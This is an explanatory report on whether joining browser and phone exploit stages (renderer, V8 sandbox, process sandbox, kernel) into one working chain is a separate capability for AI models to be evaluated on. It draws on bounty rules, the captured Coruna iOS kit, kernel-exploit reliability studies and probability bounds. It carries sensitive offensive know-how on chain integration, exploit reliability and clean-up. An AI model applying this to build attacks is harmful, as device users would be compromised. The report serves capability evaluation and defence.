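# Joining exploit stages into one working chain as a distinct AI capability

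## What a full exploit chain is

An exploit chain is a series of exploits run in sequence against the same target, each using what the previous one gained to cross the next security boundary. Attackers build chains because modern browsers and phones have several boundaries, and a single programming error rarely breaks more than one of them. A typical chain against Google's Chrome starts when someone opens a web page and ends with the attacker's code running with far more privileges than a web page should have.

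In 2026 researchers published complete browser exploit chains that they had built with AI help, and AI developers credited other chains to their models. Whether an AI that can do every stage can also build the whole chain depends on how much work it takes to join the stages, and on whether that work requires a separate skill.

### Why browsers run as several processes

Around 2006, one bad page could crash a whole browser and every tab in it. *Multi-process Architecture*, a design document from Chromium, the open-source project on which Google builds Chrome, says it is nearly impossible to write a rendering engine that never crashes or that has no security holes. The project therefore split the browser into processes, running programs whose memory the operating system keeps separate. The browser process draws the windows and manages the other processes. Low-privilege processes called renderers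 handle web content, and when one crashes, the others keep running. Graphics, networking and storage have since moved into their own processes.

The split also makes it possible to confine the renderer. Chromium's *Site Isolation Design Document* notes that a renderer doesn't need direct access to the disk, the network or attached devices, so the operating system can block nearly all such access. These restrictions form the process sandbox, and they vary by system. Esage (2026), a security researcher who catalogued the defences in Chrome 148, lists a low-privilege container on Windows, a filter on requests to the kernel (the core of the operating system) on Linux, and an isolated-process mode on Android. A renderer that needs something outside the sandbox has to send a request to a more privileged process. Mozilla's *Security/Sandbox/Process model* describes much the same design in Firefox,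 with a parent process and low-rights child processes.

Chrome's designers expect attackers to take over some renderers. Chromium's *Site Isolation* lists a renderer under an attacker's control among the threats the browser must withstand. Taking over a renderer is a significant step, but it doesn't by itself let the attacker open the user's files.

### Bugs, primitives and stages

A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can use. It first gives the attacker a primitive, which is a controlled ability such as reading or writing chosen memory. The primitive is often weak, such as access to a single byte or a write that can only add one to a number. An exploit is the program that triggers the flaw and turns the weak primitive into something useful. Azad (2020) summarised the public exploits against recent versions of the iPhone's kernel, describing each as a path from the initial primitive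 to the ability to read and write kernel memory.

A stage is one link of a chain, defined by the boundary it crosses rather than the number of bugs it uses. *Journey to Root, Episode I*, by the security firm Calif, describes a 2026 Chrome chain with five vulnerabilities. The chain has three stages by this definition: one vulnerability corrupts memory in the JavaScript engine, two get past the barrier around that engine's memory, and two take over the graphics process.

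Every stage also has a starting condition, which a researcher may be allowed to assume. The reward rules on the Chromium Blog (2012) called for a "renderer to browser exploit" and let entrants assume full code execution in a renderer, so a researcher could collect the reward without having broken into one.

### From a web page to the kernel

At first the attacker controls only the content of a page. V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, runs the page's script and limits what it can touch. The first stage of the chain breaks those limits. According to the V8 project's post *The V8 Sandbox*, every Chrome exploit caught in real attacks from 2021 to 2023 began with memory corruption in a renderer, and 60% of those bugs were in V8. The V8 bugs tend to be logic errors. In the post's invented example, a function loops through an array and runs some of the page's code while converting an element to a number.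 That code shrinks the array, and the function then writes past the new end. Memory-safe languages help little, because much of the faulty code is machine code that V8's compilers generate while the page runs.

After this stage the attacker can read and write memory, but only inside the V8 heap sandbox, which confines memory corruption in V8 to one part of the renderer's memory. Before the sandbox existed, the attacker could have altered a pointer (a stored memory address) to reach the memory of the entire process. When the sandbox is on, V8 replaces such pointers with offsets that cannot lead outside it, or with entries in a table that the attacker cannot edit. The V8 project compares this to the separation between applications and the kernel in an operating system. Escaping the sandbox requires another vulnerability, so it added one bug to the typical Chrome chain, according to conference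 slides on the design (saelo, 2024).

The V8 project's documentation explicitly states the starting condition for this second stage. It assumes that an attacker can change anything inside the sandbox at any moment and can probably read memory outside it. A harmful write outside the sandbox counts as a violation. A special build of V8 gives testers this access without requiring a V8 bug. *Empirical Security Analysis of Software-based Fault Isolation through Controlled Fault Injection* (2025) assumes the same attacker. Its tool, SbxBrk, alters data as V8's trusted code loads it from the sandbox, then checks for corruption outside the sandbox. Both the special build and SbxBrk let researchers study the second boundary without having to break through the first.

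An attacker who gets through can usually run native code in the renderer, meaning machine instructions they choose rather than JavaScript. According to Chromium's *Threat Model And Defenses Against Compromised Renderers*, the attacker can then forge messages to more privileged processes to try to trick them, but should not be able to reach other sites' cookies or saved passwords. This is because the browser process checks requests against its own records and kills a renderer that claims to be showing a site it isn't allowed to show. The next stage therefore needs native code in a renderer that is still running, plus a flaw in something the renderer is allowed to communicate with. That could be the browser process, which the process sandbox does not confine, or an intermediate target such as the GPU process, which handles graphics and has more privileges than a renderer.

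The kernel stage attacks the core of the operating system to gain full privileges. The access it requires beforehand depends on the bug. GitHub Security Lab's *One day short of a full chain* describes three bugs that lead from a malicious website to the Android kernel. The renderer had much less privilege than the Chrome app, and the kernel exploit required the app's privileges, so the chain needed a sandbox escape between the two stages.

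Other kernel bugs don't need this step. Project Zero (2025), Google's team of vulnerability researchers, found a Linux flaw in an obscure messaging feature that Chrome never used but that its renderer sandbox had left exposed. One of the team's researchers went directly from running native code in the renderer to controlling kernel memory, bypassing the browser process. The sandbox still limited how many files the exploit could hold open and blocked several common ways of claiming kernel memory, so the researcher had to find substitutes. A kernel exploit that works from an ordinary program may therefore well fail from a renderer, even if the bug can be reached from both.

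Exploit chains for phones vary in the same way. Beer (2019) reported in *In-the-wild iOS Exploit Chain 1* that three of five iPhone chains found in real use each exploited a single kernel bug that attackers could reach directly from the Safari browser's sandbox. Another of the five, which Beer (2019) described separately, used a sandbox escape before exploiting its kernel bug.

### The work between the stages

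Integration is the work of making separate stages run as one exploit. Four of its tasks belong to no single stage.

Hand-over means giving the next stage what it needs, in a form it can use. Two exploits can each work on their own and still not form a chain, because the first doesn't supply everything the second needs. In Calif's chain, the bug in V8's compiler gave control of memory inside the heap sandbox, but the escape from the sandbox also needed information that this bug did not supply, so Calif used another bug to leak it.

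Process continuation means keeping a corrupted process running normally after the exploit has run. According to Chromium, when a renderer crashes, Chrome shows a "sad tab" picture and starts a new renderer on reload. The attacker's native code stops running when the old renderer crashes. This may not matter much when demonstrating a renderer bug, since the code has already run, but it breaks a chain unless the next stage is already running somewhere else.

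Timing covers everything that must happen in a certain order or before something else intervenes. Even a single stage can have timing problems. Project Zero's Linux exploit relied on records that the kernel keeps separately for each processor core, so it could fail if the system moved the program to another core at the wrong moment. In places, the exploit checked for this and tried again. The waits are longer in a chain, because the memory arrangement that one stage sets up has to stay intact until the next stage has finished with it, while the browser continues its own work. V8's garbage collector, which frees memory that a page no longer uses, can start during that time and disturb the arrangement.

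Clean-up means repairing or removing what the exploit leaves behind. For example, V8's garbage collector walks through the live objects in memory, and a forged object left by an early stage can crash the renderer well after the later stages have succeeded. Attackers may also record that an exploit succeeded. In one of the iPhone chains, Project Zero (2019) found that a successful kernel exploit changed a system setting that code inside the browser's sandbox could read, so the attackers' code could check whether a phone was already compromised.

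### Where a "full chain" ends

People use "full exploit chain" for attacks that get quite different distances into a system. Google (2023) used it when offering a bonus for Chrome exploits. A Google hacking contest also had a task by that name, which ptr-yudai (2021) solved in three parts in *From JavaScript to Kernel*. Help Net Security's *Google to pay up to $1.5 million for zero-click Pixel Titan M* reported on Google's 2026 reward rules, which contain two further uses.

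| Use of "full chain" | Where it begins | Where it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome bonus, Google | Remote attack, little or no user interaction | Outside Chrome's sandbox |
| Contest task, ptr-yudai | JavaScript in a Chrome that the organisers had modified | Kernel |
| Android chain, GitHub | Visit to a malicious site in a beta version of Chrome | Kernel |
| AI-assisted chain, Calif | JavaScript in Chrome on Windows | GPU process |
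| Chrome reward, Help Net Security | Not specified in the report | Browser process |
| Pixel phone reward, Help Net Security | No user action at all | Titan M2 security chip, with or without lasting access |

All of these uses are valid, but the results are not comparable. Calif states its end point and adds that a chain may aim for any point between the renderer and the kernel, depending on its purpose. Even the same end point can count differently on different systems. A March 2025 copy of Google's *Chrome Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* counts code execution in the GPU process as a sandbox escape on Android, where that process runs without a sandbox, but puts it in a lesser class on other systems. By that standard, Calif's Windows chain would fall short of what Google meant by a full chain in 2023.

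The reward amounts for the upper classes in the same rules assume that the attacker already controls a renderer, and researchers who also broke into the renderer get a separate reward. A claim about a full chain is therefore hard to judge unless it specifies both what the attacker controlled at the start and the process, kernel or chip where the attack ended.

### Two success rates

"Success rate" can refer to either build success or firing reliability. Build success is whether a developer or model ever produces a working exploit or, over many tries, the share of tries that produce one. Firing reliability is the share of fresh attempts in which a finished exploit works. The two can differ widely. If a model succeeds in only one of twenty separate tries at writing a browser exploit, and that exploit works in 19 of 20 fresh launches of the browser, the model's build success is 5% and the exploit's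 firing reliability is 95%.

Build success and reliability also come at different times. Calif's team achieved build success at the beginning of May 2026, when it had the chain working on Windows. The exploit was still less reliable than they wanted, so they tuned it on and off for a couple more weeks until, by their own figure, it reached about 100% reliability. The write-up specifies one build of Windows 11 and one version of V8, so that figure may not carry over to other machines. Google's rules also require more than a single success, since a report with a functional exploit must include one that works reliably against Chrome users.

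For a patient attacker, an exploit's reliability matters more than the build success rate, because the attacker needs to build it only once and can tolerate nineteen failures during development more easily than one against the target. The build success rate is a better measure of what a model can do when nobody is there to pick out the one good attempt.

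## What human exploit writers report about joining stages

People built exploit chains for years before AI systems took part, and records of that work offer some evidence about whether joining stages is a skill of its own. Investigators sometimes capture a complete set of attack tools, academics have measured how often finished exploits work, and vendors publish what they will pay for them. This evidence is indirect because nobody made these records to find out how hard it is to join the stages.

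### A captured iPhone exploit kit

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) follows an iPhone exploit kit, a package of exploits and the code that delivers them, through three sets of users. In February 2025 Google's investigators captured parts of it from a customer of a surveillance company. That summer they found it on compromised Ukrainian websites, where a suspected Russian espionage group was using it. At the end of the year it appeared on a very large set of fake Chinese websites, mostly about finance. In one instance the operator had put a debug version online, which left every exploit and its internal code name readable.

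Coruna contained 23 exploits, which made up five full chains against iOS versions 13.0 to 17.2.1. Five gave the attacker read and write access to the renderer's memory. Another five defeated pointer authentication, a feature of Apple's chips that signs pointers so the processor can detect altered ones. Two escaped the process sandbox, and six attacked the kernel, one of them by leaking information. The remaining five bypassed a layer that protects certain memory even from an attacker who controls the kernel.

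The code around these exploits first checked whether the phone was real, which model it was and which version of iOS it ran. It stopped if the phone was in Lockdown Mode, Apple's optional hardened setting, or if the user was browsing privately. Otherwise it loaded the browser exploit for that version, then a bypass for pointer authentication. Once the attacker had code execution in the browser engine, a second loader fetched the later stages, each labeled with the chips and iOS versions it supported. At the end of the chain, another program connected to the component that the exploit had set up in the kernel and injected itself into a system process with full privileges.

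Much of this is selection and delivery, but the version ranges that Google published suggest that integration involved more. One pointer authentication bypass covered iOS 15 to 16.2, and the kit used at least three different browser exploits over that span, so the bypass had to work with what each of them left behind. The two sandbox escapes covered only iOS 16.0 to 16.6.1. On other versions the kit must have reached the kernel by another route, perhaps through bugs that the renderer could reach directly, as in three of the five iPhone chains that Project Zero analysed in 2019. A framework that handles all this needs a common way for any stage to hand over to the next. Google Threat Intelligence Group wrote that the pieces "are all connected naturally" through shared utility and exploitation frameworks. The kit also had reusable modules for getting past particular defences.

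So Coruna's developers treated joining as a separate engineering problem, and seem to have solved much of it once for the whole kit. Joining may not have been the hardest part, though. Google's investigators called the framework extremely well engineered, but they put the kit's core technical value in its collection of exploits, the most advanced of which used non-public techniques. They also did not report how the exploits kept a corrupted renderer running, what damage they repaired, or how long anyone spent on the framework. Process continuation and clean-up are the two tasks an outsider is least likely to see in a captured kit, because their code tends to sit inside the exploits.

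The Ukrainian websites later served the same kit with the same exploits. On the fake financial sites, the final payload stole cryptocurrency wallets and other financial information, which Google would not expect from a surveillance vendor. The exploits had extensive comments in native English, while the payload's modules had log messages in Chinese, so different people probably wrote the two. If so, the later operators attached their own payload to a finished chain without having to join any stages, and people who use such a kit may not need the skill required to build it. Google doesn't know how the kit changed hands, though it suspects an active market for second-hand exploits. It also warned that the groups can adapt the techniques to newly found vulnerabilities.

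### Choosing bugs that fit together

Exploit writers do some of the work of joining stages before they write the code that connects them. Esage, who spent several weeks full-time on Chrome exploits in 2026, described how the choice of one bug restricts the choice of the next. Operating systems place programs at random memory addresses, so an attacker usually needs a leak that reveals those addresses. The leak has to be in the same process as the main bug, so an attacker who exploits both the renderer and the browser process may need two leaks. In Esage's experience, each type of process in Chrome has its own architecture and typical mistakes, and she considers finding the two leaks to be separate specialised projects.

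Until Google enabled the V8 heap sandbox, a single bug in the JavaScript engine could often both leak memory addresses and run the attacker's code. Chrome's more privileged processes never had a type of bug that made both so easy. According to Esage, this is why most chains found in real attacks on Chrome avoid having to leak addresses from those processes. Some attackers escape the sandbox with a logic error, which doesn't require knowing memory addresses, or attack the kernel instead. Others do what they can inside the renderer or target an unusual configuration.

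This is a practitioner's judgement and she gives no counts for it, but it describes expertise that an evaluator would miss by judging each exploit separately. An experienced developer would see early that two strong bugs don't fit together and look for a different second one.

While working on an exploit for the browser process, Esage also ran into a defence that delays the reuse of freed memory. Chrome's published defaults suggested it was off, but Google had switched it on in the Dev channel for a field trial. An exploit developer who tests each stage on a slightly different copy of the browser could easily miss such a difference until the stages first run together.

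### How often finished kernel exploits work

Google gave no success rates for Coruna. The best measurements here for the kernel stage come from *Playing for K(H)eaps* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2022), which studied exploits for 17 real vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel. All 17 involved the kernel heap, the pool of memory that the kernel allocates and frees as it runs.

The researchers took public exploits and made a baseline version of each without any of the measures developers use to improve reliability. They then added those measures back one at a time and in combination. They ran each version 5,000 times in a virtual machine, under two conditions. The machine was either idle or running a web server benchmark that kept the processors about 81% busy. For one common size of memory block, the benchmark raised background heap activity from about one operation a second on each processor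 to nearly 58,000. A run counted as finished when the exploit succeeded or caused a kernel panic, in which the kernel detects an error it cannot recover from and stops the machine.

The averages below follow from the paper's figures for the individual exploits.

| Version of the exploit | Idle machine | Busy machine |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline, without reliability measures (17 exploits) | 52% | 26% |
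| As published by its developer (12 exploits) | 80% | 54% |
| With the researchers' combined measures (17 exploits) | 97% | 85% |

The middle row covers only 12 exploits because the public versions of the other five didn't run from start to finish and would have needed major re-engineering. This limits how well a count of public exploits shows what people can build.

Individual exploits also varied widely around the averages, with baseline success rates on an idle machine ranging from 0.04% to 99.34%. One exploit succeeded 96% of the time when the machine was idle but 0.28% of the time when it was busy, and the combined measures brought it back to over 99%. A developer who had tested the baseline version only on an idle machine would not have known that it almost always failed on a busy one.

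Zeng and colleagues traced the failures to four causes. The layout of the heap is unknown when an exploit starts, because it depends on earlier activity. The kernel may move the exploit to another processor core, which has its own list of free memory; Project Zero's researcher had to guard against this in the Linux exploit that ran from Chrome's renderer. Another program may take memory that the exploit has just freed and is about to reclaim. The kernel also postpones some operations, so it is uncertain when the corruption will take effect. Waiting longer makes it more likely that the corruption has taken effect but gives other programs more time to interfere.

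Many exploits also corrupt the kernel's records of free memory. They have to repair those records before the kernel next uses them, or the kernel may detect the damage and panic. In these cases, clean-up is part of making the stage succeed.

### Experts and reliability

The same study offers some evidence that building an exploit and making it reliable require different knowledge. Zeng and colleagues interviewed 11 kernel exploitation experts, four professional exploit developers and seven academic researchers, who had written an average of 24 complete Linux kernel exploits each. Seven of the 11 believed that defragmentation, a technique that fills the gaps in the heap before the attack, would help with every type of heap bug in the study. It helped with all five exploits that wrote past the end of a memory block. But on an idle machine it made nine of the 17 exploits worse, and the success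 rate of one fell from 98% to 0.1%.

Eight of the experts didn't know about CPU pinning, which keeps the exploit on one processor core. For one vulnerability, pinning alone raised the success rate on an idle machine from 14% to almost 100%. Three of the 12 published exploits were less reliable on an idle machine than the stripped-down baselines, even though their developers had included reliability measures.

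The sample was only eleven experts, and they were answering questions about techniques rather than debugging their own exploits, where they would have seen the crashes. Still, they were experienced and clearly knew how to build exploits, and many of them were wrong about what makes one reliable. Some professionals treat building an exploit and making it reliable as separate subjects. *Exploit Engineering*, a talk by Halbronn, Plaskett and Adams, exploit developers at the security company NCC Group, had a separate part on "Reliability and Scalability" after the part on exploitation techniques, and was meant to cover the difficulties of getting beyond a proof of concept.

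The study cannot show whether joining stages is a further skill, because each exploit attacked the kernel from an ordinary program, with no browser involved and no earlier stage that could have disturbed the machine's memory. The researchers also put the old vulnerabilities back into a single version of Linux, 4.15, so the percentages won't carry over to current kernels. The causes of failure should carry over better, since any system that runs many programs at once has to share memory and processor time among them. In a real chain, the kernel stage has to run on a device that someone is using, with a browser open, so the load on the device is probably somewhere between the study's two conditions.

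### The cost of a failed kernel attempt

A renderer crash leaves the rest of the browser running, but a kernel panic forces an ordinary computer or phone to restart because every process depends on the kernel.

After a crash, the attacker loses everything the earlier stages gained, including the compromised renderer, any code and any leaked addresses, which will be different after the restart. The chain cannot start again until the victim returns to the malicious page. The crash may also leave a log for investigators to find, and if they work out the cause, the attacker could lose the vulnerability as well as the target.

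Nearly every failed run in the study ended in a panic, so a 26% success rate in the table means that roughly three out of four runs crashed the machine. An exploit that fails without causing a panic can try again, and the researchers counted such retries as part of the same run. The success rate is therefore close to the chance of getting in before crashing the system, which is what an attacker cares about.

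It also helps explain why Coruna's developers went to so much trouble before the first exploit ran. Identifying the model and exact iOS version has almost no downside, while sending the wrong kernel exploit could crash the phone and expose the attack.

### What vendors pay for chains and for their parts

Google and Apple run bug bounties, which pay researchers for reporting vulnerabilities in their products. If a complete chain earns more than its stages would separately, the difference is what the vendor pays for joining them. Chrome's bounty rules allow roughly this comparison at three points in time.

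| Rules | Highest price for parts | Highest price for a chain | Premium for joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome, June to December 2023 | Regular reward, about $55,000–60,000 | $165,000–180,000 for the first | Three times the regular reward |
| Chrome, from August 2024 | $250,000 for a sandbox escape, $55,000 for a renderer exploit | $305,000 | None |
| Chrome, from April 2026 | $500 base for a memory-safety bug, before multipliers | $250,000 | Cannot be calculated |
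| Apple, from November 2025 | $300,000 for a one-click sandbox escape from the browser engine | $2 million before bonuses | Cannot be calculated |

In 2023, Google offered triple the normal reward for the first report with a working full chain, according to TechRadar's *Google will now pay you some serious dough to find security flaws*. Later chains would earn double, according to Vumetric's *Google triples rewards for Chrome sandbox escape chain exploits* (2023). The same article reports that Google had paid a record $605,000 the year before for a five-bug chain against Android.

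Google later dropped this premium. Its *Chrome Vulnerability Reward Program (VRP) News and FAQ* dates a major revision of the rewards to 28 August 2024. In the March 2025 copy of the rules, Google added the renderer reward to the escape reward, so a researcher who joined two exploits would get the same total as two researchers who submitted one each.

Those rules did pay a great deal for finishing a single stage. A basic report of a bug that might allow a sandbox escape earned up to $25,000, and the same kind of bug with a working exploit earned up to $250,000. The standard reward fell to between $5,000 and $10,000 if the escape worked only when the attacker won a race condition, meaning that two operations had to happen in the right order. SecurityWeek's *Chrome Sandbox Escape Earns Researcher $250,000* reported that one researcher received the maximum in 2025 even though the exploit worked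 only 70–80% of the time.

In April 2026 Google reduced its rewards for individual parts of an exploit chain. SecurityWeek's *Google Adjusts Bug Bounties* reported a new base reward of $500 for memory-safety bugs, with multipliers for how easily an attacker can reach and exploit the flaw. It quoted researchers who said some rewards were now a tenth of their previous size. Google also stopped paying extra for code execution in the renderer, according to Help Net Security. The maximum reward for a full chain is $250,000.

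The $500 base figure is for a report without a demonstrated exploit, and the multipliers could raise it considerably, so the ratio of $250,000 to $500 doesn't show how much more Google values joining than a single bug. Chains now earn more relative to single bugs because Google reduced the awards for single bugs. It did not raise the award for a chain, and if the new award includes breaking into the renderer, the most a researcher can earn for a chain from web page to browser process has fallen by $55,000.

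Around the same time, in October 2025, Apple announced that it was doubling its top award to $2 million for chains that can achieve similar goals to sophisticated spyware. MacRumors' *Apple Introduces $2M Bug Bounty for Spyware-Level Exploits* (2025) reported that the programme now emphasises complete chains over individual vulnerabilities, and that bonuses could take a payout above $5 million. The components of a chain still earn smaller rewards, according to Help Net Security's *Apple offers $2 million for zero-click exploit chains*.

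*Apple's Bug Bounty Program* (Schneier, 2025) quotes Apple's offer of up to $300,000 for one component, a one-click escape from the sandbox around WebKit, its browser engine. The $2 million award is for chains that need no action from the victim and get much further into the phone. The gap between the two awards reflects both the extra stages and the harder starting point, so the cost of joining stages cannot be separated out.

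### Scarcity and demand

Even if chains clearly sold for more than their separate stages, that would be weak evidence that joining is difficult. A buyer would pay more for a chain even if joining the stages took an afternoon, because no single stage can take over a phone by itself. Rarity would also raise the price, since all of a chain's parts have to exist at the same time and work on the same software version.

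The history of the Chrome rewards mostly supports this objection. Google paid two or three times the normal price for chains in 2023, then no premium under the 2024 rules, then nearly as much as before for chains and far less for single bugs. The difficulty of joining stages cannot have changed that way in three years. The last change was largely about the supply of reports. *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs* (Paganini, 2026) quotes Google's explanation that AI tools had made long write-ups easy to produce. Google said it now wanted concrete proof that a bug exists, and a working chain is very strong proof.

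In the same announcement, Google said it had been changing its products to make full chains increasingly difficult to achieve. This claim concerns the defences at each boundary as much as the work of joining stages, and Google did not raise the chain award as a result.

Other prices also seem to reflect what a vendor wants to learn or prevent. Google offers a bonus of up to $250,128 for defeating MiraclePtr, a Chrome defence that keeps freed memory out of use while certain pointers to it remain. That is about as much as a whole chain earns. For its Pixel phones, Google pays up to $1.5 million for a chain that reaches the security chip and survives a restart, and half that for one that doesn't survive.

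Apple's reasons are similar. It pays less for types of attack that rarely occur in practice, according to MacRumors. The Stack reported that the higher awards are meant to persuade researchers to sell to Apple rather than to bad actors through brokers, who trade in undisclosed exploits. If that is the aim, Apple's prices have to follow what brokers' customers will pay. *Apple announces $2M bug bounty for security exploits* (Ngo, 2025) also quotes Apple's head of security engineering, Ivan Krstić, on paying for "the hardest problems" alongside those that most resemble real attacks. But the hardest problem in an iPhone chain could easily be one of its stages rather than joining them.

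The prices show that vendors regard a working chain as different from a set of working parts and will pay for a demonstration of one. But the prices don't show how much of the work went into joining the parts.

### Missing failures and missing hours

All of these records overrepresent successes. Investigators capture kits that attackers considered good enough to use, and bounty programmes pay for exploits that work. Apple, for example, requires a working exploit for its stated rewards. A researcher who has two good stages but cannot make them run together would probably report them separately, so the record would list two successful components and omit the failed chain.

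Esage is unusual in describing bugs that came to nothing. One looked promising in the source code until she tested it and found that MiraclePtr protected the memory involved. Another, in the browser process, failed because Chrome keeps separate lists of freed memory for each thread, and she had no way to reclaim the memory she needed on the vulnerable thread. Each failure happened within a single stage. None of the accounts above includes a case in which every stage worked but the chain failed, which would be the most informative case about joining as a separate skill. Without a count of such failures, nobody can work out how often experienced exploit writers fail at joining stages.

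There is just as little information about time. PhoneArena quoted Apple's statement that spyware chains cost millions of dollars to develop, but that figure covers everything from finding the bugs to the finished product. Dolan-Gavitt (2026) wrote in *Zero to Calc in Six Days* that a Chrome chain used to take four people six to nine months, or 24 to 36 months of one person's work. He gave no source. His company, XBOW, won the first $250,000 award under Chrome's new rules with an AI-assisted chain, and it benefits if the old way looks slow.

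Neither figure separates joining the stages from the rest of the work. Calif's couple of weeks of intermittent tuning comes closer, since the chain already worked when the tuning began. But Calif had AI help, and the tuning may have gone into making individual stages more reliable as well as into the connections between them. To measure joining properly, a team would have to log its hours from when every stage worked alone until the whole chain ran reliably, and keep the log even if it never did.

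## Why success at each stage does not guarantee a working chain

Suppose a tester gives an AI model three separate tasks on each of many targets: break into the renderer, escape the process sandbox, and take over the kernel. Each task is a stage test, which scores one stage from conditions the tester sets up. The model succeeds at the first task on 80% of the targets, the second on 60% and the third on 70%. These figures are invented, but an evaluator with real ones would still have to work out how often the model could build the whole chain.

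### What three success rates imply

The simplest method is the product rule, which multiplies the rates to get 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.336. It assumes the outcomes are independent, meaning that success at one stage makes success at another neither more nor less likely. Out of 100 targets, the model would then pass the renderer test on 80, the sandbox test on 60% of those 80 (48 targets), and the kernel test on 70% of those 48 (33.6 targets).

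Three separate scores cannot show whether the outcomes are independent. Unless we assume they are, we can calculate only a range for the probability that all three stages succeed, with limits called the Fréchet bounds.

The model can pass all three tests on at most 60 targets, because it passes the hardest one, the sandbox test, on only 60. It reaches that upper bound if it also passes the other two tests on every target where it escapes the sandbox.

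The lower bound comes from adding up the failures. The model fails the three tests on 20, 40 and 30 targets. If no two failures fall on the same target, 90 targets have a failure somewhere and only 10 have none. For n stages with success rates p₁ to pₙ, the general rule is:

max(0, p₁ + … + pₙ − (n − 1)) ≤ P(every stage succeeds) ≤ min(p₁, …, pₙ)

The same three scores are therefore compatible with a success rate for the full chain anywhere from 0.1 to 0.6. The range gets wider with more stages. Five stages at 0.8 each have a product of 0.328, but the chain's true success rate could be anywhere from 0 to 0.8.

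Where a model falls in this range depends on why it fails. If it knows some browsers much better than others, or if some targets have weaker defences throughout, its failures at different stages will fall on the same targets, and the product of the average stage rates will underestimate how often it passes all three tests. Suppose half the targets are easy, with stage rates of 1.0, 0.9 and 1.0, and half are hard, with rates of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.4. The averages are still 0.8, 0.6 and 0.7. The model passes all three tests on 90% of the easy targets and 7.2% of the hard ones, or 48.6% overall, even though the stages are independent on any given target.

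This mixture of easy and hard targets can also mislead someone who watches the model work through the stages in order. They would see success rates of 80%, then 67.5%, then 90%. Most of the hard targets have dropped out by the last stage, so the model might seem to improve as it goes even though it hasn't.

Failures at different stages can also be negatively correlated. A model with a fixed budget may spend so much of it on the renderer that it has little left for the kernel. Separate stage tests would not reveal this, because each one starts with a full budget.

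### Starting conditions that a stage test supplies

The range from 0.1 to 0.6 describes how often the model passes all three tests on the same target. The chain itself may work less often than that, or never, because the later stages start from different states in the chain than in their tests. In the chain, the sandbox escape has to work from the state in which the renderer exploit leaves the process, and the kernel exploit has to work from the state that the sandbox escape leaves.

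When testing an exploit on its own, a developer usually has a clean process, a debugger for pausing the program and inspecting its memory, an ordinary user account from which to attack the kernel, and unlimited retries. In a chain, the same exploit may start in a sandboxed process that an earlier exploit has damaged, and it may get only one attempt.

Robotics researchers have a similar problem. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) gives the example of a robot whose grip on a bottle is good enough to fetch it but may be wrong for pouring from it. The paper argues for training robots on whole tasks instead of having a scheduler combine skills learned separately.

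For exploits, there are at least four ways in which the end of one stage can fail to match the start of the next.

One reason a chain can fail is that a stage doesn't provide a primitive the next stage needs. A test of the V8 heap sandbox gives the model full access inside it, but a real V8 bug may not supply everything the escape needs, which is why Calif had to add another bug to its chain. If the model can find and exploit a suitable extra bug half the time, the product of the stage success rates in the example falls from 0.336 to 0.168.

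The next exploit may also need an interface that it cannot reach. Many kernel bugs are in features that an ordinary program can use but a sandboxed renderer cannot. A model could exploit such a bug every time from a user account but never from a renderer, so its score on the stage test would not show whether the chain works. A developer can find this mismatch fairly easily in advance by checking what the sandbox allows. A tester can also avoid it by starting the kernel test inside the same sandbox.

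Memory disturbed by an earlier stage is harder to notice. Many exploits need objects to be in a certain order in memory, and earlier stages can disrupt that order by creating, freeing and corrupting objects. The later exploit may then work on some runs and crash on others. Even without an earlier stage, background activity made one of the kernel exploits in Zeng and colleagues' study fail almost every time.

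Finally, a chain can fail because of delays that stage tests don't measure. For example, the user may close the tab before the next stage is ready. A debugger can also hide timing problems because it pauses the program for inspection, so an exploit that depends on split-second timing may work under the debugger but fail at full speed.

Retries make the scores harder to compare. Suppose the kernel test counted a success if the exploit worked within three independent launches. A score of 70% would then mean that a single launch works only about 33% of the time. If the chain gets one attempt at the kernel, the product falls to about 0.16.

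A stage is sometimes easier in the chain than when tested alone. For example, a renderer exploit may already have leaked addresses that the tester withheld when testing the next stage.

### How a chain can do better than the product

The product rule assumes only one way through each boundary. If a model has two independent ways to escape the process sandbox, each with a success rate of 0.6, both fail 16% of the time (0.4 × 0.4). At least one works the other 84% of the time, which raises the product for the whole chain to 0.47.

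A chain can also skip a stage. If the renderer can reach the kernel bug directly, as in Project Zero's Linux exploit, the example has only two stages, and the product is 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. This assumes the kernel exploit works as well from the renderer as it did from the tester's account, which is often untrue.

The table shows how these possibilities change the example when everything else stays the same.

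| How the chain gets past the process sandbox | Success rate there | Product for the whole chain |
|---|---|---|
| One route | 0.60 | 0.336 |
| Two routes that always fail together | 0.60 | 0.336 |
| Two independent routes, but half of the first route's failures end the attack | 0.72 | 0.403 |
| Two independent routes | 0.84 | 0.470 |
| No separate escape needed | Not applicable | 0.560 |

Backup routes are most useful while a developer is still building the exploit, because a crash in the laboratory only requires a restart. The third row accounts for the possibility that, against a live target, the first route crashes the renderer before the exploit can try the second.

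Evidence from repeated attempts suggests that a model's failures at a task are often linked. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, cites an analysis by Nguyen and Fithian of agents' repeated runs at tasks from METR, a research organisation that measures AI agents by the length of the tasks they can complete. In 83% of cases, an agent either succeeded on every run at a task or failed on every run, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent. A model that fails at a task once is therefore likely to fail again, and retries help less than they would if attempts were independent. The link is probably weaker between a main route and its backup, because they rely on different bugs, but a gap in the model's knowledge of the sandbox could still defeat both.

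A stage test can also be harder than the same stage in a chain because the tester chooses the bug. An attacker who only needs to reach the kernel can abandon a difficult bug and look for an easier one.

### Exploitation as programming an unintended machine

The theory of exploitation in *Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability* (Dullien, 2017) helps explain why an exploit depends so much on its starting conditions. Dullien treats a program as an imitation of an ideal machine that its developer had in mind, with a limited set of states and rules for moving between them. Most of the time, the real computer is in a state that corresponds to one of these states or is partway through an intended move between them.

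A bug can put a computer into what Dullien calls a weird state, one that corresponds to nothing in the developer's design. The program keeps running, but it now applies rules meant for valid states to an invalid one. Each input from the attacker changes that state further, so the inputs act like instructions. The result is a weird machine, an unintended computer that the attacker can program. According to Dartmouth's *What are Weird Machines?*, a talk that predates Dullien's paper described exploitation as finding and programming such a machine through crafted inputs.

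Dullien divides exploitation into three steps. The attacker steers the program into a suitable valid state, triggers the bug to enter a weird state, and then sends inputs that break one of the program's security guarantees. An exploit is the program the attacker writes for the weird machine. The attacker has to discover what each of the machine's instructions does, because nobody designed or documented them.

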